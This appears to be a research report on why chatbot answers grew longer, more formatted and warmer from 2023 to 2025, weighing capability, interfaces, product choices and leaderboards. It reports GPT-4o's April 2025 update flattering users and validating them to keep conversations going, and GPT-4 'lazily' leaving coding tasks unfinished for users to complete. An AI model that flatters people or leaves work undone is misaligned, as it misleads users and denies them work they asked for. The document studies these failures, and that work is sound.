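Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that prompts alone can make base models give the same narrow range of answers as chat models. In their experiments, fine-tuning could reveal and amplify this similarity but couldn't create it. Chatbot text in the training data is one possible cause, but they didn't test it, and they suggest the similarity may arise naturally from the way language models learn. They studied the content of answers, not their formatting. A better test of the web's influence would train the same base model on pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, then compare the two versions' answers to chat prompts.

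### Changes that copying can't explain

Distillation from GPT-4 doesn't explain the length of every open model's answers. In mid-2023, Llama 2-70B already wrote about twice as much as GPT-4 on Epoch AI's science questions. Distillation also doesn't explain Llama 3's exclamation marks, because the GPT-4 models of that period sounded less excited.

The largest gap in this explanation is that it doesn't account for OpenAI's own models. GPT-4's answers jumped in length in late 2023, when there was no obvious outside model to copy, and copying its predecessor would have kept them about the same length. OpenAI would have had to select or reward longer answers, or train the model to do something that needed more text.

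## Can capability, the interface or product choices explain the change?

Growing capability explains part of the increase in length, mainly on problems that a model has to work through, but little else. Chat windows help explain where assistants use formatting, but not why they started using more of it. Product choices explain the most, especially about tone, because companies wrote instructions for their raters, measured what users liked and trained on the results.

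### Does more text mean better answers?

A model can often solve a hard problem more reliably if it writes down intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them, which is easier than producing 408 in one go. If answers got longer because models learned to do this, accuracy and length should have risen together, and Epoch AI recorded both.

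| Earlier and later model | MATH tokens | MATH accuracy | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June to November 2023 | 349 → 765 | 23% → 40% | 216 → 532 | 31% → 42% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 to January 2024 | 765 → 832 | 40% → 35% | 532 → 583 | 42% → 42% |
| GPT-4, January to April 2024 | 832 → 615 | 35% → 47% | 583 → 565 | 42% → 47% |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 671 → 791 | 51% → 50% | 588 → 726 | 49% → 48% |
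| GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.1 | 791 → 1,300 | 50% → 83% | 726 → 797 | 48% → 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 493 → 451 | 37% → 57% | 432 → 354 | 47% → 55% |

In late 2023, GPT-4's answers to math problems more than doubled in length and the share it got right rose from 23% to 40%, which fits the prediction. But we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from the extra text, because OpenAI had also changed the model in other ways, such as giving it more recent knowledge.

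Epoch tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, which is a cleaner test because the model is the same. Extended reasoning raised accuracy from 66% to 77% on GPQA and from 68% to 91% on MATH. So extra reasoning can improve accuracy, though here the model did most of it before giving its answer.

GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample. Between May and November 2024, its answers to the science questions in GPQA Diamond grew by 23% while its accuracy slipped from 49% to 48%. On the mock AIME, its answers grew by 35% and its score stayed at 6%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a one-point drop isn't meaningful and a small real gain could have been missed. The MATH result is more reliable because that test has 1,324 problems, enough that a five-point gain in accuracy from longer answers would almost certainly show in the scores.

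Exams may not measure what OpenAI was trying to improve. OpenAI said in its release notes that the November version could give "more thorough responses" about uploaded files. The extra length may have been useful, but it doesn't seem to have come from better reasoning.

Capability can also grow without longer answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on both tests with shorter answers, and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo did the same against its January predecessor. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 7% to 23% on the mock AIME between its May and September 2024 versions, with answers only 2% longer.

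Models with similar math scores also give answers of very different lengths. Of four models that scored 23% on MATH, the June 2023 GPT-4, Llama 3-70B and Hermes 2 Theta, which is based on Llama 3-70B, averaged between 343 and 349 tokens per answer, while the smaller Llama 3.1-8B averaged 1,309. A few runaway answers may have inflated the last figure. But the averages for five models that scored between 50% and 52% also ranged from 440 to 898 tokens, far more than differences between tokenizers could produce. Developers can apparently double or halve the length of an assistant's answers at a given level of math ability.

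Capability explains the longer answers of 2025 models better than those of earlier models. On the mock AIME, GPT-4.1 wrote nearly four times as much as the last GPT-4o and scored 38%, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. If most of that text was the model working through the problems, visible answers should get shorter once a model can reason before it replies. This fits the short answers o3 and GPT-5 gave to the question about a basketball on a ramp, although GPT-5's answer was already short with minimal reasoning.

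### Chat windows, output limits and prices

Bold type and headers are useful only if the software can display them. If the interface influenced the change, we would expect assistants to format their answers in chat windows and write plain text elsewhere. We would also expect formatting to have increased when chat windows began to support it.

OpenAI did tie formatting to the display. Its *Model Spec* (May 2024), a draft guide to how its models should behave, described a setting called "interactive". The setting was on by default, and the assistant would then use Markdown and a chatty style. When it was off, the assistant would return only the requested content, with minimal formatting, because another program might be reading the output.

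Later models followed a similar division. From the December 2024 version, o1 models avoided Markdown in the API unless the developer switched it back on, according to the OpenAI forum thread *O1 API doesn't separate code blocks with three backticks*. GPT-5 had a similar default because some developers' applications may not be able to display Markdown, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in another thread, *FYI*.

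ChatGPT already displayed formatted answers by March 2023, when Vicuna's developers converted saved conversations back into Markdown. The ability to display bulleted lists therefore can't by itself explain why an assistant would use more of them a year or two later.

Some companies also asked for formatting in their system prompts. In February 2023 Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions, part of which Willison (2023) reproduced. A longer copy that circulated online included an instruction to bold relevant parts of answers to make them easier to read. *Copilot System Prompt*, an anonymous copy of a later Microsoft prompt, apparently from March 2024, also suggested compact tables and, for long answers, headings. Both copies are unofficial, but they use the same phrase about an antihistamine as an example of bold type, so Microsoft probably developed the later prompt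 from the earlier one.

These prompts could have suddenly made Microsoft's assistants format their answers more heavily, but they can't explain formatting in models that received no such instructions. With no system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 both used bullets to answer the question about the largest planet.

Larger output limits are an even weaker explanation for longer answers, because raising a limit matters only if answers were reaching the old one. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 349 tokens on MATH but 216 on GPQA, so its limit left room for longer science answers. A limit could still shorten a long piece of code, and OpenAI advised in the *Model Spec* that an assistant facing a limit should deliver a long file in parts.

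Cheaper tokens make long answers more affordable, and GPT-4's answers got longer when OpenAI introduced the cheaper GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenAI also changed the training and enlarged the context window, the total amount of text a model can handle at once, so this case doesn't show what effect the lower price had.

GPT-3.5 Turbo offers a better comparison. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a January 2024 version whose output tokens cost 25% less. The average answer on GPQA grew from 98 tokens with the November version to 109 with the January version, but on MATH it shrank from 326 to 301. If lower prices drove length, we would expect answers to grow on both.

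### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users wanted the assistant to do more. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reported that people who asked for code might get a small part of it and instructions to fill in the rest. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found in informal tests that the complaints might be true, according to CFO Dive. The assistant could still carry out tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves.

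The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI said it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the change in its behavior was unintentional. OpenAI also said that "training chat models is not a clean industrial process" and that even training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different personalities and writing styles.

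On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo preview for developers, intended to leave fewer tasks unfinished. Ten days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 in ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024).

The complaints that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy are hard to explain by answer length alone, because at about the same time it was writing more than twice as much as the June version on exam questions. A long answer can still leave out half the code, so users could reasonably want an assistant to do more of the task without wanting longer explanations.

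The January version did write about 10% more on both of Epoch's tests. It was no more accurate on GPQA, and its MATH score fell from 40% to 35%. Those tests don't measure whether a model finishes a coding task, so the fix may have worked. But the increase in length was small, and the next version, in April, wrote less. The complaints came after GPT-4's big jump in length, so they can't have caused that jump.

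OpenAI's remark about training runs suggests that some changes in style may have been accidents. Accidents alone should make some models wordier and others terser, with no overall trend. But they can add up in one direction if a company trains several candidates and releases the one users like best. OpenAI relied on experiments and user feedback in this way for its August 2024 update to GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI asked its raters to reward

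A company can shape style more deliberately through its written instructions to raters. If it tells them to favor detail, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score detailed answers higher, whatever the raters themselves would have preferred.

OpenAI intended its *Model Spec* to guide researchers and raters working on RLHF. The company had not yet used that exact draft in May 2024, but *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said the draft reflected documentation already in use there. The draft is therefore reasonable, though indirect, evidence of what earlier raters had read.

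In its guidance on length, OpenAI wanted the assistant to give "thorough and detailed responses that are informative and educational to the user" and to take on laborious tasks without complaint. But it also wanted the assistant to avoid redundant text, since such text wastes users' time and developers' money.

Its examples show what this meant in practice:

- A user wants every variable renamed in a long Python file. OpenAI rejects an answer that abbreviates parts of the file for the user to fill in, which is almost exactly what people had complained about in December.
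- A user asks a second coding question after the assistant has already explained how to install a library. OpenAI prefers an answer with just the new code to one that repeats the installation steps.
- A user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The ideal answer runs to about 100 words on causes, prevention and when to see a doctor. OpenAI rejects "You have orthostatic hypotension."

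The last example favors a much longer answer, partly because the short one gives a diagnosis that the assistant can't justify. A rater who followed the guidance would reward completeness and penalize padding. The effect on overall answer length depends on how well raters could tell completeness from padding, and the experiments on voters and lawyers suggest that people find this difficult.

OpenAI's guidance is clearer on formatting, since Markdown was the default in chat. OpenAI also encouraged follow-up questions in chat, such as whether the user wanted more detail. These questions make an assistant sound more attentive and its answers a little longer.

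### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake in this area came from training on users' reactions. The company already used clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to guide its models. In the update released on April 25, 2025, it added a new reward signal based on those clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several reward signals and gives each a relative weight. In the simplest version of such a system, the total reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

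$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from one signal and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer wins as soon as thumbs-up has a weight above 0.2. The main signal still prefers the frank answer, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the result.

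OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, but its explanation matches the example. It said that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model then generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day, according to four employees.

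The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disliked HH. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust users' positive response.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update.

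The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also among the versions Altman called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve the March improvements in math, science and coding.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it named the thumbs-up signal, but called this an early assessment and said each of the other changes may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The thumbs-up data was probably a major cause, though OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only that data.

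This was preference training without a public leaderboard. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it serves the same purpose in training. User preferences then influenced which version OpenAI released. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions Arena, and sycophancy didn't help answers win Arena votes in Liu's analysis. ChatGPT users may respond to praise differently than Arena voters do, since they often discuss their own plans and worries.

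The episode is strong evidence about tone but weak evidence about the other style features, because OpenAI didn't report any change in length, lists or emojis.

### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Meta published a more controlled experiment with users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart emojis that people could attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, though only about one message in a thousand received one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

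They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the change in style was visible. Han and colleagues found that answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive.

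Tone can therefore change a lot while length stays the same. But Han and colleagues deliberately made sure that their reward model's scores depended little on length, to keep a small length bias from growing during training, so their result doesn't rule out that user feedback can lengthen answers.

The frequent goodbyes arose because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model trained with a high weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

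OpenAI's HH had the opposite fault, because its replies were aimed too much at keeping people talking. The effect of user feedback on style therefore depends heavily on which reaction a company measures. Han and colleagues also had a commercial reason to care about hearts, because new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week.

### Which parts of the drift each explanation fits

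| Explanation | Length | Headers, lists and bold type | Emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Fits hard problems with many steps, but not GPT-4o's growth in 2024 | Indirect at most, since long answers need more organization | Doesn't fit |
| **Interface** | Little support for limits or prices as a cause | Fits the difference between chat and API, but not a later increase in chat | A window must display emojis, but that doesn't make a model use them |
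| **Product choices** | Fits demands for complete answers, though the measured effect of the "lazy" fix was small | Fits OpenAI's Markdown default in chat | Fits warmer and more flattering answers best; the evidence on emojis is thinner |

Product choices and preference tuning overlap, because companies often implement their choices through rater instructions and reward signals. The evidence that companies intended the change is strongest for tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, over several years, OpenAI's tone team helped turn ChatGPT from "a prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend.

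Better reasoning probably accounts for some of the jump in length of GPT-4's answers in late 2023, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of a preference for fuller answers.

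## How much of the drift can be attributed to leaderboards?

Leaderboards probably contributed to the drift, but they didn't start it, and nobody has measured their share. Most of the growth in the length of OpenAI models' exam answers between mid-2023 and late 2024 came within six months of Chatbot Arena's first ranking, when the site had little commercial influence. Headers, bold type and emojis became much more common between 2024 and 2025, when developers were watching the site closely. But formatting kept increasing after Arena published a ranking that adjusted for it.

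### A world without public votes

The effect of public preference leaderboards depends on how the assistants of 2025 would have written without them. Developers would still have had paid raters, thumbs-up buttons and LLM judges, and might have spent more on all of them. The comparison is therefore with a world that has no public votes but still collects people's preferences in other ways.

If $Y$ is a measure of style, such as average length, the share of the drift due to leaderboards is

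$$\text{share} = \frac{Y_{2025}(\text{with leaderboards}) - Y_{2025}(\text{without})}{Y_{2025}(\text{with leaderboards}) - Y_{2023}}$$

In Epoch AI's data, the median non-reasoning model wrote 371 tokens per science question in 2023 and 794 in early 2025. Nobody can observe what the 2025 figure would have been without leaderboards. If it were 700, a number made up for illustration, leaderboards would account for 94 of the 423 added tokens, or 22%.

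The shares of the drift attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose OpenAI lengthened its answers to win leaderboard votes and another company then copied the longer style. The second company's longer answers would be due to both leaderboards and imitation, since removing either would have prevented them.

### Other routes to the same style

Leaderboards may have changed the style of answers by influencing developers' decisions about training and release. But style has other possible causes, and some of them also affect leaderboards.

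A model's capability and its maker's product goals may each affect both the style of its answers and its leaderboard rank. A stronger model may write out more steps and also win more votes. A company that wants a friendly consumer chatbot has reasons both to give it a warm tone and to seek a high rank on a public site.

The effect of private preference data is harder to separate from that of leaderboards, because both reflect the same human tastes. If most people like fuller answers, Arena's visitors and a company's paid raters will both favor them. An assistant trained on those raters' choices will then drift toward what Arena's voters like, even if nobody at the company looks at the ranking.

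If a developer copied GPT-4 because its answers were good and cheap to collect, it adopted the same style independently of leaderboards. But if leaderboard votes had already influenced GPT-4's style, imitation spread their effect to other companies, and an analyst who adjusted for imitation would mistakenly remove part of that effect.

Voters' preference for longer answers would give developers a motive to lengthen their models' answers, but it doesn't show that developers acted on it, since the preference would look the same either way. Even that motive is uncertain, because some of the longer answers in Liu's analysis won because stronger models wrote them.

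The increase after 2023 doesn't show how much leaderboards contributed either. Arena opened about six months after ChatGPT, so nearly every other change to chat assistants also came after Arena began, including the spread of preference tuning and of GPT-4's outputs. There is also no comparison group of major assistants that leaderboards couldn't have influenced.

LMArena found that the weight voters gave to style was fairly stable from April to July 2025, so a growing taste for style is unlikely to explain the drift, at least for that year. A steady preference could still cause continuing drift if developers moved a little closer to it with each release.

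### How much growth came before Arena mattered?

Arena published its first leaderboard in May 2023, when it was a university project. In September 2024 it moved to its own website. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explained that the move was meant to give a maturing project more independence. On April 17, 2025, Arena announced that it was becoming a company. By the end of that month, Willison thought billions of dollars of investment depended partly on its scores. In May the company, LMArena, announced $100 million in seed funding.

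The day Arena announced its company is too late a starting point for its commercial importance, because developers can care about a ranking long before anyone invests in it. Arena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and Google and OpenAI were trading first place by November of that year. Counting only from the announcement would mean that Arena's commercial importance couldn't explain any of the growth in Epoch AI's data, because the last models in the data date from that same month.

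March 2024 is a more reasonable dividing line, although some developers may have paid attention to leaderboards earlier. OpenAI's answers to the science questions had already grown 2.46-fold between June and November 2023, and they grew another 1.36-fold by November 2024. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the increase came in the first five months.

The timing looks different at other companies. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 306 tokens in April 2024 and 807 that December. Mistral's largest model went from 367 in February to 582 in November, and Alibaba's from 335 in June to 714 in September. By then developers could easily have had Arena in mind, but GPT-4's answers had also already grown longer, so imitation of GPT-4 fits the timing equally well.

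### A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate what would have happened without some cause. It compares the change in a group exposed to the cause with the change in a similar unexposed group, using the second change to estimate how much the exposed group would have changed anyway.

To try it here, suppose that OpenAI tuned its models to win votes and Anthropic didn't. On the science questions, GPT-4 averaged 216.5 tokens in June 2023 and GPT-4o averaged 725.6 in November 2024. Claude 2 averaged 199.9 in July 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 353.9 in October 2024. Because the growth is proportional, we divide one ratio by the other:

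$$\frac{725.6 / 216.5}{353.9 / 199.9} = \frac{3.35}{1.77} = 1.89$$

If OpenAI's answers had grown by the same factor as Anthropic's, they would have reached $216.5 \times 1.77 = 383$ tokens. They reached 726, which is 89% longer, but this is not a valid estimate of the leaderboards' effect because almost every assumption behind it fails.

The most serious problem is that Arena ranked Claude alongside GPT-4, and Anthropic could see the same votes as OpenAI. At best, the calculation compares how the two companies responded to Arena, and any effect Arena had on both cancels out. Treating OpenAI as the exposed company also assumes what the calculation is meant to test, since there is no direct evidence that OpenAI tuned its released models for votes.

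The method also assumes that the two companies' answers would have grown at the same rate without leaderboards. Analysts usually check this by comparing trends from before the cause appeared, but that's impossible here because both starting models came out after the first ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic also had different customers and different ideas about how an assistant should sound, so there's little reason to expect equal growth.

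The result depends heavily on which versions we compare.

| Period and test | OpenAI's growth | Anthropic's growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to late 2024, science | 3.35 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| Mid-2023 to early 2024, science | 2.69 | 2.16 | 1.25 |
| Mid-2023 to spring 2025, science | 3.68 | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| November 2023 to late 2024, science | 1.36 | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| Mid-2023 to late 2024, MATH | 2.27 | 1.74 | 1.30 |

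Most of the 89% comes from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the endpoint, because its answers were unusually short for its time. Replacing it and GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reduces the estimate to 24%. Starting from the two companies' November 2023 models reverses the result, because Anthropic's answers grew faster than OpenAI's from that point. By this method, leaderboards would have shortened OpenAI's answers during the year when Arena was becoming more influential.

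If Anthropic or its raters learned to like the style of OpenAI's models, Claude's growth includes part of the effect we are trying to measure. With only two companies, any other difference between them, such as OpenAI's new training data or Anthropic's rater instructions, could account for the whole gap.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would cover only exam questions. Arena's visitors mostly ask for information, advice and writing. A developer could make its model's answers to such requests longer and more cheerful without changing how the model solves a physics problem.

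### Style control as a change of incentives

A better test would use a time when Arena's scoring changed but little else did. The best candidate is late August 2024, when LMSYS introduced style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and formatting. Extra length could raise a model's score in the original ranking but should add almost nothing in the adjusted one. If the ranking was making answers longer, they should have stopped growing once developers began to aim for the adjusted score.

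They mostly didn't stop. These are average tokens on the science questions for the last version before style control and the first one after it.

| Model line | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 589 (August 2024) | 726 (November) | +23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 357 (May) | 441 (September) | +23% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 475 (July) | 582 (November) | +22% |
| Llama 70B, 3.1 to 3.3 | 677 (July) | 807 (December) | +19% |
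| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 421 (June) | 354 (October) | −16% |

This is weak evidence against a leaderboard effect. Style control was at first an optional view, and companies could still advertise their rank in the original one. Google released its new Gemini less than four weeks later, which was probably too soon to change the model's training.

Arena's own conversations cover a longer period and include formatting. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared answers from June to August 2024, mostly before style control, with answers from April to July 2025. The last two columns below divide the averages by length to separate heavier formatting from longer answers.

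| Average per answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, per 1,000 tokens | 2025, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 563 | 995 | – | – |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Bold elements | 6.2 | 18.0 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Numbered items | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%, and the share with an emoji from 2% to 15%. A language model rated 12% of the earlier answers and 18% of the later ones as positive in tone. Emoji use was far below the 70% that the Washington Post found in ChatGPT messages, perhaps because Arena's data mix many companies' models. The increase in emoji use is therefore more informative than its level.

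These are the best counts so far of formatting and emojis over time, and they show a large change within a year. Caoui also estimated how individual models differ after adjusting for topic and date. Among OpenAI's models, the June 2023 GPT-4 used the fewest headers and the least bold type, and the March 2025 GPT-4o used the most of both. This is surprising because OpenAI's testers thought the March version was less formatted, though they were presumably comparing it with the previous version.

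Part of the overall increase may come from a change in what users asked. Requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19% of English battles while math fell from 11% to 4%, and advice may contain more bullets than math answers do. The models on the site also changed. The averages are partly meant to capture that change, but they also depend on which companies had the most models in the sample.

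If developers had been responding mainly to the adjusted ranking, they would have had little reason to add headers, bold type and bullets after August 2024. So either they were still aiming for the unadjusted ranking or something else drove the increase. The averages don't show which of these is true.

Arena's later decision to make style control the default would be a stronger test, because it changed the ranking that most people see. The switch probably happened between April and mid-July 2025. In early April, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was second on the main leaderboard and fifth with style control, so the main leaderboard was still unadjusted. An August 26 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* returns the search leaderboard to the "ordinary Bradley-Terry" method, which implies that style control had become standard by then. The log begins on July 14 and has no entry for the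 switch, which suggests that it happened earlier.

GPT-5 came out that August and gave much shorter answers to some questions, as the incentive explanation would predict. But OpenAI's o3 had already given short answers in April, and GPT-5.2 later became wordier again on simple facts. The recent flattery episode had also given OpenAI other reasons to reconsider style. Arena redesigned its site in May, so the voters and questions changed at about the same time as the ranking.

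The search leaderboard could provide a cleaner comparison. Arena removed the style adjustment from that leaderboard because style affects votes differently in search, which left developers with two rankings with different incentives. If companies do tune for Arena, their search assistants' answers should have become longer and more formatted after August 2025, relative to those of their ordinary chat models. A researcher would still have to allow for differences between search and chat answers, but could compare each company with itself.

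### Better tests

Comparing an Arena-specific model with the released version of the same model removes most other explanations. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick came from the same company in the same month, so differences in style between them are unlikely to come from capability or a general trend. In Caoui's charts, the experimental version has the longest answers, the most bold type and the most positive tone of any Llama model on the site, but the released version uses more headers.

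Meta's tuning for human preference changed length, bold type and tone in the expected direction. But comparing the two versions shows what a company can do when it tunes for votes, and Meta didn't release the version tuned for votes for download. To estimate the effect on ordinary assistants, we would need a similar comparison for a model that people actually used.

A training experiment could measure how much Arena votes contribute to the drift beyond the effect of ordinary preference data. A researcher would make three versions of one model: one without preference tuning, one tuned on comparisons by paid raters, and one tuned on the same number of Arena votes. Suppose their answers to everyday questions averaged 400, 560 and 600 tokens. Then general human preferences would account for 160 of the 200 added tokens, and Arena votes for the other 40. Singh and colleagues trained models with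 different amounts of Arena data, but they were testing whether it raised win rates and did not compare it with data from paid raters.

Even after this experiment, researchers would need the companies' own records to learn how much Arena data the companies use and whether they choose between finished models by leaderboard rank.

The randomized style trials that LMSYS proposed would reliably estimate how much style raises a model's leaderboard score, but we would still have to find out whether developers responded to that incentive.

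### What did users gain from the new style?

Caoui's main purpose was to estimate how much better off users were in July 2025 than a year earlier, and how much of the gain came from smarter models. The study is a preliminary draft by an economist at the University of Toronto. It treats a vote as a consumer's choice between two products, and describes how much user $i$ values model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ as

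$$U_{ipm} = \beta^R_i(p)\,X_{pm} + \beta^L_i(p)\,X_m + \xi_m + \varepsilon_{ipm}$$

$X_{pm}$ is the answer's style, including length, formatting, readability and tone. $X_m$ is the model's capability, measured by benchmark scores, how much text it can handle and whether it reasons before answering. The two $\beta$ terms are the user's tastes, which can vary with the prompt. The last two terms cover unmeasured quality and chance.

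Caoui estimated these tastes from Arena votes, then calculated how much users would value three sets of models: those available in July 2024, those available in July 2025, and a hypothetical set with the capabilities of 2025 but the average style of 2024. To make the results apply beyond Arena, Caoui weighted the prompts to match the topics people bring to ChatGPT.

| | July 2024 | 2025 models with 2024 style | July 2025 | Share of gain from capability |
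|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users pick the best model for each prompt | 4.60 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 61% |
| Users stay with one company | 3.38 | 4.43 | 5.21 | 58% |

By this estimate, style changes produced about 40% of the benefit. When users pick a model for each prompt, capability accounts for 71% of the benefit in coding but 56% in practical guidance, where presentation matters more.

The split depends partly on whether length counts as style or as part of capability. Caoui counts it as style, but acknowledges that the estimated value of length probably includes some value from completeness, since a longer answer may be more complete. The draft mentions a version that treats length as part of capability but doesn't yet give its results, which would presumably attribute less of the gain to style.

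Another choice in this calculation works in the opposite direction, by inflating the gain from capability. The value of a set of models is, apart from a constant, $\ln \sum_m e^{\delta_{ipm}}$, where $\delta_{ipm}$ is the predictable part of $U_{ipm}$. Adding models raises this value even if they are no better than the existing ones. Caoui lists 11 models for 2024 and 22 for 2025. Doubling a set with equally good models adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, about two thirds of the 1.06 attributed to capability in the table's first row. The gain from style, also 0.69, comes from comparing two versions of the same 22 models, so it isn't inflated in this way. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish that capability mattered more than style.

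The 40% figure also doesn't show why style changed. If companies had learned users' tastes entirely from their own raters, style would have accounted for the same share of the gain. And because the estimate infers users' tastes from Arena votes, a company that tuned its model for Arena would automatically appear to have benefited consumers.

The estimates show that voters slightly favor answers with emojis on average, but that individual tastes vary widely. If those tastes follow the bell curve the study assumes, about 47% of users dislike emojis. This suggests that the small average effect on votes reflects divided opinion rather than indifference. A company that added emojis for everyone would therefore have displeased almost as many voters as it pleased.

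### The case for a large effect

Goedecke argues most directly that leaderboards encouraged this style. Once models are strong enough, he argues, most people can't easily tell which answer is better, so they choose the longer and friendlier one. AI companies know this, and a high rank brings them publicity and money. Singh and colleagues add that private testing and better access to Arena's data let large companies overfit their models to the leaderboard.

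Arena's supporters agree that the site influenced developers, but they approve of this. Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, which invested in Arena, called the site's data an "indispensable ingredient" in how leading labs improve their products. Investors have an interest in saying so, but Caoui also thinks that companies monitor and respond to Arena's users, because the companies feature its rankings so prominently in their marketing.

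The effect of leaderboards could also extend beyond the companies that tuned for votes. If OpenAI or Google changed a popular assistant to raise its rank, other developers could have imitated the new style. Differences in tone between companies also fit the idea that leaderboards contributed to the drift. Caoui found that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta sounded increasingly positive, while Anthropic's, which often ranked below their reputation, hardly changed.

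That pattern could equally reflect product goals, since Anthropic may have wanted a calmer assistant. Goedecke's example also suggests that pressure from leaderboards was limited. Claude Sonnet was widely admired for most of 2024 despite its modest rank, so a company could succeed without catering to Arena's voters.

### The case for a small effect

Much of the evidence that leaderboards had a small effect comes from people who were studying something else. Training on GPT-4's ratings made Tülu's answers longer, training on users' heart emojis made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and training on thumbs-up clicks probably helped make GPT-4o flattering. None of these cases involved a public leaderboard. Mark Zuckerberg also said that Meta preferred to learn from its own users.

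Anthropic's later models also suggest that leaderboards had a small effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its predecessor despite its low Arena rank, and in Caoui's charts all the Claude 4 models use more bold type than any earlier Claude. If Anthropic was trying to win votes, it had little success, so its answers more likely changed for other reasons.

Arena has cautioned that its analyses of formatting and tone are observational. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the charge that Arena favored large companies, but even equal access would have let every developer tune for votes.

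The evidence that leaderboards had only a small effect is strongest for the early growth in the length of OpenAI's answers, which came before Arena had much influence, and for emojis, which won few votes. It is weaker for the bold type, headers and warmer tone that spread from mid-2024. Private preference data alone could have produced those changes, but the companies also had access to Arena's data.

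## What did developers do to reverse the drift, and did it work?

Developers made some assistants briefer, plainer and less flattering, but several of the changes didn't last. Researchers found ways to stop preference tuning from lengthening answers, often with little loss of quality. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to change formatting and tone through training, written rules and user settings. Some of these fixes caused new problems. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and a rule against bullet points may have pushed Claude toward prose that reads like a list.

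### Charging for length

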